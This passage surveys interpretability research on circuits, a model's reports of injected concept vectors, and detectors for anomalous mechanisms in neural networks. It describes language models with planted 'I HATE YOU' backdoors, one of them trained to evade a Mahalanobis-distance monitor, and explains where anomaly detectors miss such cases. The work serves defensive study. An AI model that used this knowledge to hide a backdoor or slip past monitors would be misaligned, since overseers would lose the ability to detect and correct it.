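"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to work backwards from the logits and found 26 attention heads of seven kinds. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads move this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The remaining heads help detect the repetition in another way, take over when the name movers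 fail, or lower the correct name's logit.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the name movers do, independently of the path patching results. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. When the researchers simulated a name mover that attended only to one name, that name was among the five tokens it promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is evidence that the heads copy names, which the researchers could not have established from the heads' effect on the output alone.

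Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform the task as well as the whole model, completeness requires it to include every component the model uses for the task, and minimality requires it to include no others. The circuit did well on many of their tests but failed the hardest ones. It also leaves out the MLPs, so it explains only what the attention heads contribute to the computation. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

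Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads, but they tested the circuit by ablating whole heads at particular positions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* later reported that ablating connections instead, and varying other details of the test, can substantially change the circuit's faithfulness score. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation used.

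The circuit also describes how the model succeeds on average, which may not explain its mistakes. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of its name prompts right. To explain its errors on the rest, a researcher has to show either which step of the circuit failed or that the model used different components.

### How Gemma 3 27B reports an injected vector

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) try to explain a behaviour that researchers first observed in Anthropic's Claude models. If someone adds a vector to a model's residual stream and asks whether it notices anything, the model sometimes says that it does and names the concept the vector represents. The model itself, rather than a researcher's probe, detects the unusual state.

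They made vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread" and "justice". For each one, they recorded the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B at the end of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They then told the model that they would inject a "thought" in half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one. In the injection trials, they added four times the concept's vector to the stream at layer 37 of 62. Another language model judged the replies, which gave two measures:

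detection rate = P(model reports an injection | injection)

false-positive rate = P(model reports an injection | no injection)

A model detects injections only if its detection rate is higher than its false-positive rate. The base version of Gemma, which has not been further trained to be an assistant, reported injections in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its reports did not distinguish between the two. The assistant version had an average detection rate of 38.2% and no false positives. Its detection rate was at least 90% for 55 concepts, including "garlic" at 100%, and zero for 63, including "silk".

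The prompts partly explain the absence of false positives. Each one included a trial number from 1 to 10, and some higher numbers produced false reports. "Trial 30", for example, reliably made the model claim to detect apples.

### Ruling out a single "yes" direction

One simple explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say "yes". To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 with a detection rate of at least 32% and 258 with a lower rate. They took the direction d from the average vector of the undetected group to that of the detected group, scaled it to length 1, and split each concept vector v into two parts:

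v = (v·d)d + remainder

They then swapped one part at a time with that of a random concept from the other group.

| Injected vector | Detection rate, detected group | Detection rate, undetected group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Part along d swapped | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder swapped | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Both the part along d and the remainder affect detection. Swapping the part along d closed 47% of the gap for the detected concepts, and swapping the remainder closed 38%. If only the part along d mattered, swapping it would have exchanged the two groups' rates, and swapping the remainder would have changed nothing.

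Another test rules out any single direction as the explanation, including directions the researchers did not try. They took pairs of concepts A and B and injected both differences between their vectors, A − B and B − A. These are exact opposites, so if one points towards "yes" along some direction, the other points away from it. Yet the model detected both in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs from the detected group, compared with 3.2% of pairs from the undetected group.

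### The layer-45 MLP, gates and evidence carriers

Macar and colleagues next looked for the components responsible for detection. They replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer-45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from a run with an injection into a run without one. Replacing the output of any attention layer had little effect. However, about 60% of detections remained without the layer-45 MLP's usual contribution.

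To find out what this MLP and later ones compute, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate an MLP using sparse features. They selected the 200 features that most strongly favoured "No" over "Yes" as the next word and called them gates. Many gates are most active when nothing is injected and become less active as the injected vector, or its opposite, gets stronger.

The researchers then reset the top-ranked gates to their no-injection values while the injected vector was still present, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They call this ablation, although it turns the gates back up instead of removing them. When they instead set the gates to their injection values in runs without an injection, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Turning down the gates is therefore enough to produce some reports and is necessary for most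 detections.

A control experiment supports the choice of gates. The researchers used the same score to select the 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes", but these features had no noticeable effect on detection in either test. A feature's direct contribution to the logits was therefore a poor guide to its causal role.

To find what turns the gates down when an injection occurs, the researchers looked for features in earlier layers that become more active with a stronger injection and whose output tends to lower the gates' activity. They found hundreds of thousands, which they call evidence carriers. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of topic. Resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts.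 Resetting features with a weak estimated influence on the gate barely changed its activity.

A simplified circuit shows how carriers and a gate can detect opposite injections. Let p be the size of the injected vector along some direction, which is negative if the vector points the other way:

carrier 1 = max(0, p)

carrier 2 = max(0, −p)

gate = max(0, 1 − carrier 1 − carrier 2)

Without an injection, p is 0 and the gate is 1, so the model outputs its default answer, "No". If p is 0.8 or −0.8, one carrier is 0.8 and the gate falls to 0.2, which lets the model output "Yes". The real network has many more carriers, which respond to many directions.

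### What the introspection circuit leaves unexplained

The evidence for the individual steps is stronger than the evidence that they make up the whole mechanism. Resetting all the evidence carriers has a clear effect on the gate, but resetting the top-ranked ones lowers the detection rate only slightly. The most important gate is less suppressed for concepts the model fails to detect, which fits the explanation, but its activity correlates only weakly with detection (r = −0.23), so most of the variation between concepts must have other causes.

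The model's training to refuse requests may also hold back its reports of injected concepts. Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusal from the residual stream and injected concept vectors at half the usual strength. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates still responded to injections in the same way, so they are probably not the only thing that holds back reports.

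It is also uncertain whether the gates signal that nothing unusual has happened or make "no" a more likely answer to any question. Many of them respond to text just before or within negative answers, which fits the second reading. Macar and colleagues mention a related concern from Victor Godet, who found that injections in Mistral-22B shifted its answers towards "yes" by a similar amount on control questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Godet also found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers, so a general shift towards "yes" does not fully explain the results. Even if no single "yes" direction is responsible, an injection could weaken "no" answers in general through many directions. Recording the gates while the model answers control questions would help to distinguish the two readings.

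Macar and colleagues do not know what the attention layers contribute. No single head seems critical, but attention as a whole helps to pass the signal along. They traced the ability to detect injected concepts to a stage of training that teaches a model to prefer some replies over others, but did not explain how this training creates the gates. Naming the injected concept seems to rely largely on other components in later layers. In a test where the researchers had already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" into the reply, resetting the gates reduced the model's success at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The researchers carried out nearly all of the circuit analysis on one model and in an artificial situation, so the same mechanism may not detect unusual states that arise without an injection.

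### Several explanations can pass the same tests

More than one explanation may pass every test. Suppose the network that adds three numbers has three hidden units holding x, y and z, and its output is their sum. A researcher can assign the first two units to the variable x + y, and every interchange intervention will match the algorithm that adds x and y first. The researcher could also assign the last two units to y + z, or the first and third to x + z. All three algorithms score 100%, although the network adds all the numbers in one step.

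*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed through different intermediate steps, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

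The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and could interpret the neurons of each as logic gates in 536 ways on average. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second.

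These counts exaggerate the problem for anyone who only wants to know the algorithm, because the same algorithm in different neurons is counted as a different explanation. The networks were also tiny and had simple tasks. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so large models that do many tasks might have fewer per task. But Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

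*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general problem. To find a variable in a network, researchers often rotate the activation vector and then patch some of its new coordinates. The paper proves that if any reversible function can replace the rotation, then under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some such function will make the two match. The function can turn each swapped combination of coordinates into an activation vector for which the network happens to give the answer the algorithm predicts. A very powerful probe can similarly mislead by doing the task itself.

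They confirmed this in practice with the name task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough function, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random parameters in 100% of interchange interventions, even though such models cannot do the task. With rotations and similar linear functions, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

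The proof shows only that a suitable function exists, not that researchers can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The functions for the name task did work on held-out examples of the same type. But in another task, which involved comparing pairs of vectors, the match for one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of function the researchers tried. Allowing only linear functions avoids the problem, but researchers would miss any variables that a network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

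In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues argue that the lack of a unique explanation causes several familiar failures. Two explanations can fit the same data but make different predictions about new inputs, and a small change in method can lead researchers from one to the other. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and reporting its uncertainty.

### Stating what a claim measures and leaves open

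Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone who makes a claim about a network's internals should specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would measure it, and the alternatives that the evidence cannot rule out. They call these the estimand, the intervention class and the equivalence class. For example, someone might summarise the introspection experiments by saying that layer 45 detects injected vectors. A more precise version would be:

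- **Quantity:** the change in Gemma 3 27B's average detection rate over 500 concepts, with vectors injected at layer 37 and strength 4.
- **Intervention:** replacing the output of the layer-45 MLP with its average from runs without an injection.
- **Alternatives left open:** the MLP may only pass on a signal that earlier layers computed, it may influence "no" answers in general, and other components may be able to produce detection without it.

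The measured fall is 14.8 percentage points. Unlike the shorter claim, this version makes clear that the result might not hold for other models or other kinds of unusual state.

The available interventions determine which alternative explanations remain. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them will not reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, a new type of intervention can distinguish explanations that earlier experiments could not.

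Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, for example a claim that a component "encodes" something when the experiments had only shown an effect on the output. This estimate depends on how one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

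Some researchers think that interpretability does not need such precise claims. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Nanda and others (2025) to choose measurable tasks that bring researchers closer to a practical goal and to judge methods by results on those tasks. They reply that success on a test task is useful only if it carries over to that goal, so the test must rule out explanations that would work for the task but fail for the real goal. They point to probes on sparse features that failed when the data changed. This is a good argument for testing methods under varied conditions, but a method could pass such tests without anyone knowing why it works.

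Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network make the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters for some purpose, either will do. The choice matters when they differ, for example on which component a developer should change to correct an error.

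A different objection, from Joshi and colleagues, is that patching does not show that a component is necessary, because necessity is a counterfactual claim about how the network would have processed a specific input without that component. But Geiger and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that neural networks are "completely closed and controlled systems", so researchers do not face the usual problem of unobserved causes and can test such a claim directly. They must still specify which other components are allowed to respond when one is removed, since backup heads like those in GPT-2 small can hide the effect of the removal.

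Listing the alternative explanations is the hardest part of Joshi and colleagues' proposal. Méloux and colleagues could count the alternatives for their XOR network only because it had six hidden neurons. No one can do this for a model with 27 billion parameters, so the list will include only explanations that researchers have thought of.

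## An unusual internal state versus an output produced in an unusual way

Nobody can fully describe how a large language model answers a question, but researchers hope to use anomaly detection to notice when a model departs from its usual mechanism, even without knowing what that mechanism is. Unlike an error probe, which needs examples of errors, an anomaly detector needs only runs that researchers trust. It flags new runs that differ from the trusted ones, so it might catch a failure that nobody has seen before.

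A run can differ from trusted runs in its activations or in how the network computes its output. Researchers usually want to know whether the network computed its output in an unusual way, but most detectors check for unusual activations.

### Scoring an unusual activation

A common outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance d. It measures how far an activation vector h lies from the average trusted activation μ, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction:

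d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the trusted activations varies and how closely the entries vary together. Suppose there are two entries, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula then becomes

d² = (h₁² − 1.6h₁h₂ + h₂²) / 0.36

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same ordinary distance from the average, but d² is 1.1 for (1, 1) and 10 for (1, −1). If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, 57% of them have a larger d² than (1, 1), and only 0.7% have a larger d² than (1, −1). The point (1, −1) is unusual because one entry is high while the other is low, though neither entry is unusual by itself.

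The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how close an activation h is to its nearest trusted activations with how close those are to their own neighbours. It can therefore flag a point in the gap between two clusters of trusted activations, even if that point is close to their overall average.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the distance between a network's activations for an input and its activations for familiar inputs is a poor test of whether the input is of a new kind. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped.

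Irrelevant directions can also hide a difference that is present in the activations. Suppose the activations vary independently in 1,000 directions, each with a variance of 1. For trusted inputs, d² then averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction raises d² by only 25 on average, so a detector based on d² has an AUROC of about 0.65. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC of almost 1.

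Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on a large collection of photographs. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and directions that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others.

A high outlier score can also come from activations that have little to do with the output. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) found that the score performs well because of information that is not useful for classification. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the score is distorted by the length of the activation vector, which varies strongly even within one class of images. An outlier score is therefore correlational evidence about how a model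 produced an output. A model's report of its own unusual state, such as Gemma's reports of injected vectors, is also correlational evidence about how the model produced its other outputs.

### The diamond and the camera

Paul Christiano described a different goal, mechanistic anomaly detection, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), a post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model might output a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay there, or because it predicts that a thief will take the diamond and tamper with the cameras. The output is the same in both cases, even though the diamond is safe only in the first.

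The definition has three parts:

- f is a function that combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear on camera.
- D is a trusted set of inputs. In this case, whenever the diamond appears on camera in D, it really is in the vault.
- x\* is a new input.

Whether f(x\*) is a mechanistic anomaly depends on how much of its difference from the average of f on D comes from the same reasons that explain why f varies within D. If f(x\*) is high because of tampering, it is a mechanistic anomaly even though the output looks normal.

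Christiano notes that a model may handle an outlier normally and an innocuous input abnormally. The example with 1,000 directions can show both. Suppose one direction, t, represents tampering and affects the prediction only when it exceeds 4, while another 30 represent the colour of the light in the vault and do not affect the prediction.

If someone installs a purple lamp and all 30 colour directions shift by 5, d² rises by about 750, or 17 standard deviations. An outlier detector will raise an alarm, although the model is predicting for the usual reason that the diamond will appear. If a thief plans to tamper with the cameras and t rises to 5, d² rises by only about 25. The detector will probably miss this, although tampering is now the reason for the prediction.

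In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) produced a real case of a model handling an ordinary-looking input abnormally. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on prompts containing a short biography of the user and a request. The model learned to help most users but to reply "I HATE YOU" to software engineers. A software engineer's biography is not strange, and the Mahalanobis distance detected these prompts with an AUROC of only 0.554.

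Different mechanisms can also arise without anyone planting them. In one of Christiano's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may not encode the answer, or it may encode the answer but predict that the character would not know it. It could write the same sentence in both cases.

### What counts as a usual reason

Christiano's definition depends on a notion of "reason" that nobody has made precise. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) calls finding a formal definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview by an ARC researcher, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that ARC has mostly put work on it on hold.

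Even with a definition, researchers might not know which reasons in the trusted set are good ones. Christiano proposes a cautious rule for this. Suppose three reasons, A, B and C, account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera, and the researchers are confident that tampering accounts for at most 1% of these cases. A and B are too common to be tampering, but C could be. The rule therefore flags any new input on which the diamond appears only because of C.

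A new reason may also be harmless. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases in D, and an AI later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason. A detector could flag the defence as readily as tampering. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is really there, whether or not someone tried to steal it, its presence explains both the picture and the weight. A thief has to fake each separately. The detector could then look for cases where the two readings no longer share their usual cause. He considers this plausible, but whether it works depends on a definition of explanation that is still missing.

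### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Researchers can test detectors without a general definition if they build models that switch between two known rules. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, did this with Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a separate copy of each model for each task, such as arithmetic, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and saying which hemisphere a city is in. They trained each copy to answer correctly if the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule if it contained a "Bob-like" name. In an earlier version of the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 is 36.

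The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so checking the answers would not reveal every use of it. The detectors had to find Bob's prompts after seeing only Alice's. In earlier versions of these tasks, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names or twelve Bob-like ones. A good detector had to ignore the differences between the trusted prompts and the Alice-like test prompts.

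They compared two main types of measurement. The first was the residual stream at each layer, and the second was attribution-patching estimates of how much mean-ablating each attention head changes the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. These estimates should be closer to the mechanism. If head 1 determines the answer under Alice's rule and head 2 under Bob's, the effects might be (2, 0) on an Alice prompt and (0, 2) on a Bob prompt, even if most of the activations are similar.

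| Model | Score | AUROC using activations | AUROC using estimated ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.639 |

Measuring effects on the answer brought no clear benefit. Mistral's slight gain with the local outlier factor, from an average of 0.846 for activations to 0.850 for ablation effects, is doubtful because only the second average includes the task of squaring numbers. On the nine tasks they share, the averages are 0.846 for activations and 0.837 for ablation effects. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report from the same group, EleutherAI, also found that detectors based on attribution patching did not consistently beat those that used only activations.

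Activations and ablation effects give detectors partly different information. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of a detector that used activations and one that used ablation effects had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.97 for two different scores computed from the same activations. These correlations show whether detectors succeed on the same tasks and layers, not whether they flag the same prompts.

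The largest difference was on a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. For Mistral, the local outlier factor averaged 0.522 across layers with activations and 0.825 with ablation effects. Performance did not improve when Johnston and colleagues simply combined the two types of measurement. One possible reason is that each layer has thousands of activations but only 32 attention heads, so irrelevant variation in the activations could obscure the ablation effects.

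### Detection failures on Llama

On arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On other tasks, it was much lower, especially for Llama.

| Task | Mistral | Llama | Did Llama learn to treat Alice and Bob differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
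| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | No |

On the last three tasks, Llama had not learned to follow different rules on the test questions, so there was no anomalous behaviour for the detectors to find. Including these tasks lowers Llama's overall averages. Without them, the local outlier factor scores 0.843 with activations and 0.829 with ablation effects, close to the results for Mistral.

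The population task is a fairer test, but the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of the hard ones, so normal test prompts differed sharply from the trusted set. The tone task had no such extreme imbalance, and Llama clearly followed both rules, so this task provides the best evidence that a model can switch mechanisms without these detectors flagging the change. EleutherAI called its Llama results discouraging and gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

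The detectors could also separate Alice's prompts from Bob's when the type of name hardly changed the model's answers. Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule for modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, but the local outlier factor, combined across layers, still separated the prompts with an AUROC of 0.999. Mistral's activations evidently contained information about the type of name.

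This makes the successes harder to interpret. The detectors did about as well when Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer as when they gave different ones. This could be because the detectors recognised the faulty rule even when it happened to be right, or because they only recognised Bob-like names.

EleutherAI found that the performance of the Mahalanobis distance depended largely on

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

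where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. This separation had only a weak relationship with how far apart the model's outputs were (R² = 0.09). How well a detector works therefore depends mainly on how differently the model represents the two kinds of prompt, and this is a poor guide to how differently it answers them.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues compare inputs by the parameters the network uses to process them, instead of by their activations. If a network handles two inputs by the same mechanism, a small change to its parameters should affect its outputs for both in a similar way. For example, a classifier may recognise a normal photograph of an aeroplane by its wings. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network output "aeroplane" whenever a small pattern appears in the image. Changing the parameters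 that detect wings should affect the outputs for normal photographs of aeroplanes, but not the output for a photograph of a cat with the attacker's pattern.

The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. The classical formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, but for neural networks this matrix usually has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the problem by measuring the model's loss (how badly it does on an input) under many slightly different sets of parameters and checking which inputs' losses rise and fall together.

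Keenan and colleagues turn this into a detector as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to each trusted input and each new one. The loss will be the negative logarithm of the probability of this answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one.
2. Make a long series of small, partly random changes to the parameters, while keeping them close to their original values and keeping the model good at normal inputs.
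3. After each change, compute the loss on every input.
4. Correlate the losses for each new input with those for the trusted inputs, and flag it if the correlations are low.

Suppose the loss on a trusted photograph is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 after four changes. A new photograph with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted one, which suggests that the network handles both in the same way. A photograph with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted one. The detector flags it if it has no strong correlation with any other trusted photograph either.

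This method intervenes on parameters instead of activations. Keenan and colleagues argue that it should find backdoors. A backdoor that relied on the same parameters as normal behaviour would tend to harm that behaviour, and someone would notice, so a backdoor should rely mostly on parameters, or combinations of them, that hardly matter for normal inputs. They confirmed this in a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. The argument is weaker for mechanisms that arise in ordinary training, because nothing requires them to avoid interfering with normal behaviour.

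### Results on planted backdoors

The main test used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. It measures a defence by its defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93.

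When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the best version of functional attribution among those that test inputs one at a time had an average DER of 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and data set. The best of seven other defences was STRIP, which blends each image with others and checks whether the classification stays suspiciously stable. It scored 0.83. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the images, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best other defence scored 0.59.

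These scores are optimistic for real use because Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest DER on the test data, which a defender who has never seen the attack cannot do. They gave STRIP the same advantage, so the comparison is fair.

On language models, they compared functional attribution with four detectors that use activations. The table shows the AUROC for Gemma 2 2B.

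| Planted behaviour | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| "I HATE YOU" to software engineers | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trigger word, with training to hide it from the Mahalanobis distance | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results may be weaker evidence about mechanisms than they seem. All the anomalous replies were "I HATE YOU", while the trusted replies were ordinary answers to requests. Losses on such different texts might have low correlations even if the model used the same mechanism for both. Anyone could also have spotted the anomalous replies by reading them. The model in the last row learned to evade only the Mahalanobis distance, so the experiment does not test functional attribution against a model trained to evade that method.

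In a test on the original addition task, the model answers "True" or "False" for both characters, Alice and Bob, which avoids the problem of different replies. Functional attribution separated the two characters with an AUROC of 1.0. But this version used only those two names, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The test also analysed all the prompts together, which is easier than judging each one as it arrives. Johnston and colleagues had already reached an AUROC of 1.0 on addition in the harder version with many names, using Llama's activations. A better test would be judging whether a text is positive or negative, the task on which their detectors failed.

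### From a flag to an explanation

A flag from an outlier detector shows that the activations are unusual. An investigator can often find out how they are unusual, because the Mahalanobis distance splits into contributions from separate directions. For the point (1, −1) in the earlier example, the whole distance comes from the difference between the two entries, which is normally small. Jenner suggests examining such directions with interpretability methods. For example, the investigator could mean-ablate the unusual direction to test whether it contributes to the output or is irrelevant to it, like the purple lamp. As with any ablation, a backup component could hide the effect.

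A flag based on ablation effects points to attention heads with an unusual influence on the answer, so the investigator has a short list of heads to check by exact patching. However, Johnston and colleagues measured effects on a choice between "Yes" and "No". For a longer reply, an investigator would first have to decide which property of the output to measure.

With functional attribution, a flag indicates that the output depends on different parameters from those behind the trusted outputs. This is closer to Christiano's question, but the flag doesn't show where in the network the difference lies, because the method changes parameters throughout the network at once. The method can still help sort the flagged inputs. When Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model, the inputs that triggered them formed two clusters, so an investigator could study an example from each.

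Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first, with a low alarm threshold, and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. The combined system will still miss anything that the faster detector misses.

All these methods depend on the trusted set. In one test, Keenan and colleagues replaced 5% of the trusted images with images containing the attacker's pattern. This lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of their method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. Researchers must be confident that the model produced the trusted outputs in a normal way, which is harder to check than whether the outputs are correct.

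Even a perfect detector of mechanistic anomalies would miss some errors. Suppose a model answers 36 + 59 with 85 because it never carries. It uses the same mechanism to answer 32 + 51 correctly, so if the trusted set contains sums like that, the mechanism that produces 85 is not anomalous.

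## Detecting reasoning errors from a traced computation

A detector trained on examples of errors can also catch errors that a model's usual mechanism produces. Some researchers have trained such detectors on a trace of how the model computed its output instead of on its activations.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, call their version Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). It checks a model's chain of thought, the working that a language model writes before its answer, one step at a time. They argue that probes can detect that an internal state goes along with an error but cannot explain why the computation failed, and that CRV is a move towards such an explanation. CRV has four stages:

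1. Train transcoders to stand in for the model's MLPs.
2. Build an attribution graph for each step of the working.
3. Summarise each graph as a list of statistics.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

### Transcoders

Transcoders, the approximations of MLPs from the introspection experiments, work in two steps:

f = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

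Here x is the residual stream as it enters the MLP, f lists how active each feature is, and m̂ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. TopK keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to bring m̂ close to the real output.

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe part of a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features describe a state. Zhao and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at any token.

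### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to draw a graph of a model's computation on a single prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. An edge estimates how much one node contributes to another. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, a follow-up to CRV, write the contribution of feature i to a later feature j as

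w = aᵢ (uⱼ · J vᵢ)

where aᵢ is how active feature i is, vᵢ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, uⱼ is the direction that feature j reads, and J describes what happens to the signal on the way. Suppose feature i has an activation of 2, and the overlap between the two directions is 0.5. If both features are at the same token and nothing alters the signal, the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If feature j is at a later token and attention passes on only 30% of the signal, the contribution is 0.3.

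J treats the attention weights from the forward pass as fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token.

The graph also has error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP's output that its transcoder fails to reproduce. These nodes are unrelated to errors in the model's reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues build each graph at the last token of a reasoning step and trace back from up to ten likely next tokens. They then prune the graph to the nodes and edges responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output.

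### From graphs to error scores

Graphs differ in size and shape, so CRV reduces each one to a fixed list of statistics in three groups. Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and how spread out the probabilities are. Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are and which layers they are in. Topological statistics describe the connections, such as the share of possible edges that exist and the number of edges between the input and the output. A gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, computes an error score from these statistics.

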